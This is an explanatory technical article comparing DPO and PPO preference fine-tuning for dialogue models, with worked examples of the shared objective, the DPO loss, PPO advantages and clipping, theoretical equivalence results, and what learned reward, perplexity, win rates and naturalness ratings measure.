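# DPO versus PPO for fine-tuning dialogue models: what comparisons show about reward fit and naturalness

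## What are DPO and PPO, and what do comparisons of them measure?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two methods for fine-tuning a language model to give replies that people prefer. PPO, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, has the model write replies, scores them with a second model that imitates human judgement, and adjusts the first model towards higher scores. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has already marked the better one, without having it write new replies for scoring. Researchers have compared the two since 2023, and their results conflict, partly because they did not all measure the same thing.

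### From text predictor to dialogue model

A dialogue model is a language model that produces the next reply in a conversation. It is first pre-trained, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes as learning to predict masked or future words in a huge amount of text. Chat models learn to predict future words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label the data.

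A pre-trained model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

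Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of conversations with good replies, and developers mask out the user's side so that the model learns only to answer. Because SFT only presents examples to imitate, it can't show that one acceptable reply is better than another, or that a certain kind of reply is bad. Preference tuning, the stage that uses DPO or PPO, works on whole replies and includes bad ones. The "untuned" model in a DPO–PPO comparison is therefore rarely a raw text predictor and can usually hold a conversation already.

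### Preference pairs and the reward model

Lambert sketches two answers to a user who writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One tells the user that they'll be fine and should stop overthinking it. The other says that this sounds stressful and suggests one quick practice run and then some rest. If an annotator picks the warmer answer, the user's message, the chosen reply and the rejected reply form a preference pair. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expertly written replies.

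PPO-based tuning and DPO both usually turn these choices into numbers through the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each reply $y$ to a context $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

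Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the warm reply has a score of 2 and the blunt one a score of 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so judges should pick the warm reply roughly 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 would raise that to about 95. Adding ten to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so an average score of 6 from one Bradley–Terry reward model is not necessarily better than an average of 4 from another.

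A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take the SFT model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, called the learned reward, and train it to score chosen replies above rejected ones. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the warm reply and 1.31 if the annotator chose the blunt one, so choices with a lower predicted probability change the weights more.

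Some reward models are trained on scores instead of pairs. In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 10, that people had given 1,600 Japanese dialogues on twelve qualities, such as empathy and trust. The model's outputs have a fixed scale, which makes a rise of half a point easier to interpret.

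### One turn through each pipeline

PPO uses the pair about the presentation only to train the reward model. After that, it needs only the user's message. The policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the model being trained, writes a new reply, and the reward model scores it. Another model, the critic, predicts at each token how well the reply will score. PPO then makes tokens more probable if they led to a better score than predicted and less probable if they led to a worse one, while limiting how much one update can change the policy. The updated policy writes the replies to the next batch of messages.

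This takes a lot of hardware. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the initial policy. Training updates the policy and the critic throughout.

DPO trains the policy directly on the pair. It computes each reply's probability under the policy and under the reference model, then raises the warm reply's probability relative to the blunt one's, with a larger update where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the blunt reply's falls further. The policy generates no text during this process and no reward model scores anything, so only the policy and the reference model need to be in memory. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can avoid keeping it in memory too by computing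 its probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and storing them. By Lambert's figure, this halves peak memory.

People often describe DPO as tuning without a reward model, which is accurate for the training itself. But the better reply in each pair still has to be chosen, and a reward model can be used to do this before training. Yoshida and colleagues had their chat model write two replies to each context, scored both with a reward model, and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. Because their PPO and DPO runs used the same reward model, it makes sense to compare how closely each method followed it.

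Both methods use the reference model to limit the policy's drift, which they measure by KL divergence. This is the average, over replies the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply is under the policy than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows as the policy concentrates on replies that the reference model would seldom produce. A setting called $\beta$ determines how strong the penalty for drift is. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. Ahmadian and colleagues add that without the penalty the model's text loses coherence.

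### Fresh replies and fixed ones

PPO trains on replies that the current policy has just written (on-policy data), while standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset. This may matter more than the difference in their formulas. If the policy starts opening every reply with an apology, PPO scores those replies with the reward model. DPO provides no direct training signal about the habit if no pair in the dataset contains such an opening. However, PPO pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including replies that it scores highly by mistake.

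DPO datasets differ in how closely their replies resemble what the policy would write. In the outline in Rafailov and colleagues' paper, the reference model writes both replies in every pair. But they expected people to reuse public datasets in practice, and suggested first training the reference model on the chosen replies when the model behind a dataset is unavailable. Later practice has varied. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 and datasets from around its release in November 2024 supported including some replies from the model under training. The teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, instead took chosen replies from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and rejected replies from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the replies. Iterative DPO repeats the method in rounds, each with fresh replies from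 the current model and new labels from a reward model. So "DPO" in a comparison can mean rather different things, and some versions come close to PPO in the data they use.

### A short history

PPO dates from 2017. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues showed that a program could learn Atari games from people's choices between pairs of short clips, and by 2019 researchers were applying the idea to language models. Others copied the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT (2022): SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then PPO on 31,000 prompts. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI said ChatGPT used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

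The DPO paper appeared in May 2023 but had little effect for some months. According to Lambert, the breakthrough models of that autumn, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, depended on the discovery that DPO needed a lower learning rate. By 2024, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes had converged on SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That year DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is similar to PPO but has no critic. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), removing the critic saves close to half of a run's memory.

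In 2026 GRPO has largely replaced PPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant reinforcement-learning method for language models and the default in most open-source frameworks. DPO is still used as one stage among several. *Thomson* (2026) applies it before reinforcement learning, for its low cost, and *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) applies it after. But the stages that Lambert lists for GLM-5, a model from February 2026, go from SFT straight to reinforcement learning. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons and says it is still used because it is simple.

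### Four measurements, and why they can disagree

Comparisons of the two methods report some mix of learned reward, perplexity, win rate and human ratings of naturalness. Yoshida and colleagues reported all four. They tuned two Japanese chat models on a collection of 20,000 short empathetic dialogues, with a separate run for each of their twelve qualities. These are the results for one model, calm2-7b-chat, in the runs that aimed at "personality":

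| Measurement | Untuned | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, 0–10 (higher is better) | 6.00 | 6.02 | 6.59 |
| Perplexity under the untuned model (lower is more predictable) | 38.55 | 41.10 | 31.93 |
| Average human rank for personality, 1–3 (1 is best) | 2.14 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
| Share of replies ranked level with or above the untuned model's | – | 73% | 83% |
| Human rating of naturalness, 1–5 (higher is better) | 2.48 | 2.71 | 2.51 |

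DPO leads everywhere except in the last row.

The learned reward is the average score that the reward model gives to the replies a tuned model writes. It is the most direct test of whether a method worked, since training aims to raise this score. How well it reflects the quality of the replies depends on the reward model. In this study, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.76 with human scores for personality on dialogues held out from its training, against 0.27 for GPT-3.5 with a prompt. That is a strong correlation, but the reward model can still overrate some replies. Yoshida and colleagues noticed that dull answers such as a bare "Yes" could score well. The reward model can also underrate improvements. PPO raised the reward by only 0.02, yet the human rater placed its replies clearly above the untuned model's for personality.

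Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it depends on both the text and the model that supplies the probabilities. Here the untuned model supplied the probabilities for the tuned models' replies. The result measures how predictable the replies are to the untuned model, although researchers usually report it as a measure of fluency. A stock phrase can therefore score better than a vivid, well-written sentence.

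A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's reply to another's. The judge may be a person or a language model. Language models have known biases as judges, and Lambert mentions GPT-4's bias towards length and its preference for outputs that resemble its own. Yoshida and colleagues allowed equal ranks and counted a tie with the untuned model as a win, so a method that changed nothing would score 100%. Their win rates of 73% and 83% therefore shouldn't be read against a break-even point of 50%.

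For naturalness, the rater judged on a five-point scale whether each reply was a natural response to the conversation so far. The instructions for the personality ranking explicitly excluded naturalness and fluency. DPO can therefore rank first for personality and still score below PPO for naturalness, because a reply can be full of character and still be an odd thing to say at that moment. The 0.2-point gap in the last row is small and could easily be chance, since one rater judged 100 items for each quality. PPO's average is higher than DPO's, but all three averages fall between "unnatural" and "somewhat undesirable" on the study's scale.

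## What does each method optimise?

In theory, PPO and DPO both optimise for a model that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference model. PPO samples replies from the model being trained and updates the model according to the rewards they earn. DPO starts from an algebraic solution to the same objective and fits the model to it using preference pairs. The algebra is exact, but its assumptions hold only partly in a real training run, and much of the theoretical dispute is about how much that matters.

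### The shared objective and its optimum

Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as a trade-off between reward and drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over contexts $x$ from a dataset and replies $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second term subtracts $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

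Suppose a model has only three possible replies to a message: "Yes." (A), a specific warm reply (B) and an off-topic one (C). The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Leaving the model untuned gives an average reward of 1.1 with no penalty. Always giving the warm reply raises the average reward to 2, but the KL divergence is then $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20. Subtracting it leaves a total of 0.80, which is lower than the untuned model's 1.1.

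The best policy lies somewhere between. To find it for one context, put the reward and the penalty under one average (the arguments $x$ and $y$ are left out to keep the line short):

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right looks like a distribution over replies, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, fixes that and defines a new policy:

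$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
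| A: "Yes." | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| B: warm | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| C: off-topic | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Here $Z$ is 3.78, and the objective reaches $\log 3.78$, or 1.33. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the warm reply's probability to 0.81. At $\beta = 5$, the policy stays so close to the reference model that "Yes." remains the most probable reply, at 0.49 against 0.36 for the warm reply.

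This table is easy to compute by hand because it has only three replies. For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{235}$ strings of 50 tokens. That is too many terms to calculate the optimum directly, so PPO and DPO avoid the sum in different ways.

### The DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy (again without the arguments):

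$$r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\beta\log Z$$

For the warm reply this is 0.67 + 1.33, which recovers its reward of 2. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a given context, and a Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression into Bradley–Terry therefore removes $Z(x)$ altogether. With $s(y)$ for the term that remains, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the result is

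$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(y_1)-s(y_2)\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues then put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. This turns $s$ into the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

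$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. In place of a separate KL penalty, $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities must move to express a given preference. At 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, an implicit-reward gap of 1 requires the odds between the two replies to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so spread over 50 tokens, this is a factor of only 1.22 per token.

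The gradient shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient, so the last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front weights each pair by the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 when the chosen reply's implicit reward is higher than the rejected reply's by 1, and to 0.05 when it is higher by 3, but it is 0.88 when the chosen reply's reward is lower by 2. The $\beta$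 outside scales the whole step. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

This lead is measured relative to the reference model. If "Yes." falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and the warm reply rises from 0.30 to 0.33, the implicit rewards are already in the right order, even though "Yes." is still the more likely reply. The gradient also includes only the two replies in the pair. The probabilities of other replies change as a side effect, because all probabilities must sum to 1 and the same weights produce every reply.

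### One PPO update

PPO samples replies and updates the policy in small steps to increase the shared objective, without using a closed-form expression for the optimum. In the version that Ahmadian and colleagues describe, each token is a separate action, and the reward model's score is applied only at the final end-of-text token. The KL penalty applies at every token, as $-\beta$ times the log-ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

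Take a made-up reply of four tokens, with a reward of 2 and $\beta$ at 1:

| Token | Log-ratio to reference | Reward at this token | Total from here on | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 (end) | 0.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | +0.1 |

The rewards add up to 1.7, the score of 2 minus the whole reply's log-ratio of 0.3. Averaging this total over sampled replies gives the shared objective.

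Before each token appears, the critic estimates the total reward still to come, which is called the value estimate. The advantage is the actual total minus this estimate. Training makes tokens 1, 2 and 4 more probable and token 3 less probable. The critic also trains on the actual totals to improve its estimates.

The table uses the simplest advantage, the actual total minus the forecast. PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation, in which a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the actual outcome counts. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the table's values. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses the actual reward for one token and the critic's forecast for the rest, so token 1's advantage would be −0.1 + 1.5 − 1.2, or 0.2. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but add error from the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless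 dialogues and found that the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped, which suggests that noise isn't the main problem when training begins from a competent model.

PPO then limits the step. Let $f$ be the token's probability under the policy as it is being updated, divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the reply. (This older policy is not the reference model.) For each token, PPO maximises

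$$\min\big(f\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(f,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

where $\hat A$ is the advantage. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of token 1 from 0.10 to 0.11 increases this quantity from 0.50 to 0.55. At 0.12 it reaches 0.60, and beyond that the clipped term holds it there, so the token gives no reason to go further in this update. For a negative advantage the limit works in the other direction, at 0.8. The clip removes only the incentive to overshoot: if a token with a negative advantage has become more probable, the full correction still applies.

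Clipping gives PPO much of its reputation for stability, but it may do little here. Ahmadian and colleagues report that it was active less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. Without it, PPO comes close to REINFORCE, a much older algorithm with the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

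where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. Set beside the DPO gradient, this makes the difference plain. Both consist of log-probability gradients with weights. In DPO the weight depends on how well the policy already separates the pair. Here it depends on how well the policy's own reply scored.

### Where each one stops

In the three-reply example, PPO starts from the reference model, where the average reward is 1.1. The advantages are −0.1 for "Yes.", +0.9 for the warm reply and −1.1 for the off-topic one. As the warm reply becomes more probable, its KL penalty grows, while the other two start to receive a bonus for being less probable than under the reference model. At the optimum, the penalised reward is 1.33 for all three, so no reply scores above the average and the updates cancel out.

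That figure of 1.33 is $\beta\log Z$ again, the term that cancels in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it works as an ideal baseline, which PPO has to approximate with a critic or some other estimate.

DPO reaches the same optimum by matching preference percentages. The rewards of 2 and 1 imply that annotators choose the warm reply over "Yes." 73% of the time. If the labels split 73 to 27, the loss for the pair is lowest when the implicit-reward gap $g$ satisfies $\sigma(g)=0.73$, so $g=1$. The log-ratio between the two probabilities must therefore be $\log(0.3/0.5)+1$, or 0.49, which makes the warm reply 1.63 times as probable as "Yes." The optimum in the table has the same ratio, 0.59 to 0.36. Comparisons with the off-topic reply fix the remaining ratio, so DPO arrives at 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 without being given any reward values.

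Now suppose that the warm reply wins every time. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(g)$, which keeps falling however large $g$ gets. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that the probability of a reply that always loses then goes to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. They confirmed this with three possible replies and one label for each pair, with the labels giving a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all probability on the top-ranked reply at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

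Annotators usually label each pair of replies in a language-model dataset only once, so a reply that 80% of people would prefer appears in the data as a certain winner. When a reward model does the labelling by marking the higher-scoring reply as chosen, as in Yoshida and colleagues' study, a lead of a tenth of a point produces the same label as a lead of three points. DPO trains only on these labels, so it loses the size of the lead, which PPO still uses.

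In practice the gap grows ever more slowly, since the pair's weight is down to 0.007 when $g$ reaches 5, and developers stop training while the gap is still finite. A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, as its loss also favours an infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that PPO suffers less because developers regularise the reward model and leave it somewhat underfitted, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. This is plausible, but they offer it as an observation about practice and didn't test it. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with one that targets a fixed log-ratio gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises going past it.

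### Are PPO's solutions a subset of DPO's?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known theoretical case against DPO. According to its theorem, DPO can produce every policy that PPO can, plus some that PPO can't. Here, PPO's policies are those that can result from fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and then maximising the shared objective, and DPO's are those that minimise the DPO loss on the same dataset.

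The inclusion follows from the algebra above. Every policy corresponds to an implicit reward, and its DPO loss equals the reward-model loss of that reward, so no policy can have a DPO loss below the lowest reward-model loss. The optimal policy for the best reward model has exactly that loss. PPO's solution is that policy, so it also minimises the DPO loss.

To show that DPO has extra solutions, Xu and colleagues use three actions and a dataset with a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

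| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero, and it doesn't include the probability of $y_3$. DPO may therefore put 90% of the probability on $y_3$, a reply nobody has judged. PPO can't, because its optimum multiplies each reply's reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

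This relies on some reply having a reference probability of exactly zero and on a model minimising the loss, which requires $b = 0$. Neither is possible for a language model, because its softmax output gives every token a positive probability. So $b$ can approach zero but never reach it.

The first assumption matters most. In the earlier example, the warm reply is preferred to "Yes." 73% of the time, and no comparisons involve the off-topic reply, whose reference probability is 0.2. The DPO loss is then minimised by any policy in which the warm reply is 1.63 times as probable as "Yes.", including one that gives the off-topic reply a probability of 0.90. But the same pairs don't determine a reward model's score for the off-topic reply either. If that score happened to be 5.1, PPO would also give the reply a probability of 0.90. Rafailov and colleagues' first theorem generalises this result.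 When every reply has positive reference probability, every reward function corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each context. The two methods therefore have the same set of solutions if there are no limits on what the models can represent.

A reply can still be so rare under the reference model that its probability is effectively zero. Suppose that $y_3$ has a reference probability of one in a million. For PPO to give it a probability of 0.9 and $y_1$ only 0.1, the reward model would have to score $y_3$ about $15.3\beta$ higher than $y_1$. That would be an implausibly large error when $\beta$ is 1, but when $\beta$ is 0.1 it is about 1.5 points, which is plausible. So how well the KL penalty protects PPO depends on $\beta$ and on how wrong the reward model can be.

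Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that if a reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy that maximises the shared objective has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most $2R/\beta$. They found no equivalent bound for DPO. They also criticise Xu and colleagues' counterexample for allowing arbitrarily large reward errors and requiring noiseless preferences, and they build a stricter one in which the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are each only slightly too low. With $\beta=1$ and an error of 0.1, the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$ add up to 0.905, and the remaining 0.095 can go to $y_3$. The KL divergence is then infinite, though again only because the reference model gives $y_3$ no probability.

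Shared weights also affect which of the permitted policies training will find. If each of the three replies had its own independent setting, DPO on the pair of "Yes." and the warm reply would leave the off-topic reply at about 0.20, where it began. Real models share weights across replies, so training on one pair can also change the probability of a third reply. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely replies, described by features that place $y_2$ halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$. If annotators prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ 73% of the time, fitting DPO with $\beta=1$ gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen reply has become less probable, and the probability of $y_3$, which was never in the data, has doubled. If $y_3$ really is the best reply, the model has generalised well, which is how Song and colleagues use the example. If $y_3$ is nonsense, this is the failure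 Xu and colleagues warn of, and it occurs even though no reply has zero probability. PPO would reach the same result with a reward model built on the same features.

The two methods can differ only if the reward model and the policy generalise differently, or if PPO's penalty on freshly sampled replies penalises drift that DPO allows. Two experiments suggest that this happens. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible replies each, using a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-reply pairs. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some replies outside the data, and DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of such replies low. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on freshly sampled replies to DPO, with no reward model, and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. The average KL divergence fell from 44.9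 to 27.1 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries more often. These results are stronger evidence than the theorem is that DPO drifts in ways the shared objective would penalise. They don't show that PPO gives better dialogue, which Xu and colleagues tested in separate experiments.

### When both reach the same policy

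Theorems in this area assume that PPO finds the exact maximum of the shared objective, which a real run only approaches. Under that assumption, the two methods reach the same policy if three conditions hold. They must use the same reference model, the same $\beta$ and the same preference data, with PPO's reward model fitted to those data. The best-fitting rewards must be finite, which rules out pairs in which one reply always wins. The comparisons must also cover the possible replies well enough to determine all the ratios between them.

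Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, if a finite best fit exists, DPO gives the same policy as training a reward model and then optimising exactly against it. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, so any distortion from using that model affects both methods in the same way.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this slightly, showing that the equivalence holds if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and the best policy is among those available. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen otherwise. Its example has three equally likely replies with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, corresponding to A, B and C. The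 policy has a single adjustable number, which can make A more probable only by making B less so. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns that A beats C, so it makes A more probable and B, the best reply, less probable. With $\beta$ at 10, the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.97. Maximising the shared objective with the true rewards would move the number in the opposite direction and raise the average to 1.02.

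The example exaggerates, because a language model has billions of parameters. But the number of possible replies is vastly larger, so the general point still holds. When the policy can't express the ideal answer, DPO's compromise depends on which pairs are common in the dataset. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with a perfect reward model and a limited policy, the two-stage method is always at least as good as DPO, while with a limited reward model, DPO can do better. These results assume unlimited data. With finite data, the methods can differ even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct one case where only a few of many features affect the reward, and a reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to find them.

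Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition, that the methods are equivalent only if the optimum makes the preferred reply the more probable one. Equivalence in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' sense doesn't require this, as the three-reply example shows. There the condition fails once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.96, because the higher probability of "Yes." under the reference model then outweighs the difference in reward. Yet at $\beta=5$ the optimum makes the warm reply 0.73 times as probable as "Yes.", and DPO fitted to the 73% preference gives exactly the same ratio. Yang and colleagues do usefully show that the DPO loss can fall while the rejected reply is still the more probable one under the policy, and that the pair's weight shrinks as training proceeds, which makes it harder to close the remaining gap.

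Song and colleagues call the equivalence "folklore" because it requires the implicit reward to be accurate for every possible reply. Training can at best make that reward accurate on average over replies like those in the data.

### How both differ from pre-training

In pre-training and SFT the loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of each token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

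Minimising the DPO loss brings the model closer to the data in forward KL divergence, which is an average over text in the dataset and is high when the model gives some of that text low probability. PPO minimises a reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is an average over the model's own replies and is high when those replies have low probability under the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Leaving out some acceptable replies raises this divergence much less, so a model can lower it by producing a narrower range of replies.

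DPO's loss is also a cross-entropy, but for predicting which of two replies won, so only the ratio of their probabilities under the policy matters. If the policy's probabilities for "Yes." and the warm reply are both divided by ten and the difference goes to the off-topic reply, the cross-entropy of the warm reply rises by 2.3, but the DPO loss for the pair doesn't change. SFT on the winning replies would have a different problem. It would match how often each reply won, regardless of the reference model, so with the 73% preference it would give the warm reply a probability of 0.73, "Yes." 0.27 and the off-topic reply 0.

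Pre-training lowers perplexity directly, since perplexity is computed from this same cross-entropy. PPO's objective contains a version of the cross-entropy too, which becomes visible when the KL penalty is split in two:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,H(\pi)$$

The first part of the KL term rewards replies that are probable under the reference model, and the second, the entropy $H(\pi)$, rewards variety. PPO applies both to the replies the model generates during training. DPO's optimum has the same trade-off, but DPO training doesn't measure how probable the model's new replies are under the reference model.

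## What does perplexity show about fluency, and how does each method move it?

Researchers report perplexity as a measure of fluency, but it directly measures how predictable a text is to a particular model. In comparisons of DPO and PPO, the term refers to two different measurements, and tuning can improve one while worsening the other.

### Perplexity, token by token

Take the user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, and a model that scores the reply "That sounds stressful." Suppose it gives each token the following probability, based on the user's message and the reply so far:

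| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| That | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| sounds | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| stressful | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The last column averages 1.21, so the perplexity is e^1.21, or about 3.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.3 equally likely tokens. If the third word were "purple", with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would rise to 19, so the measure can detect nonsense. But "Yes.", with token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.7, which is lower, and therefore better, than that of the sympathetic reply.

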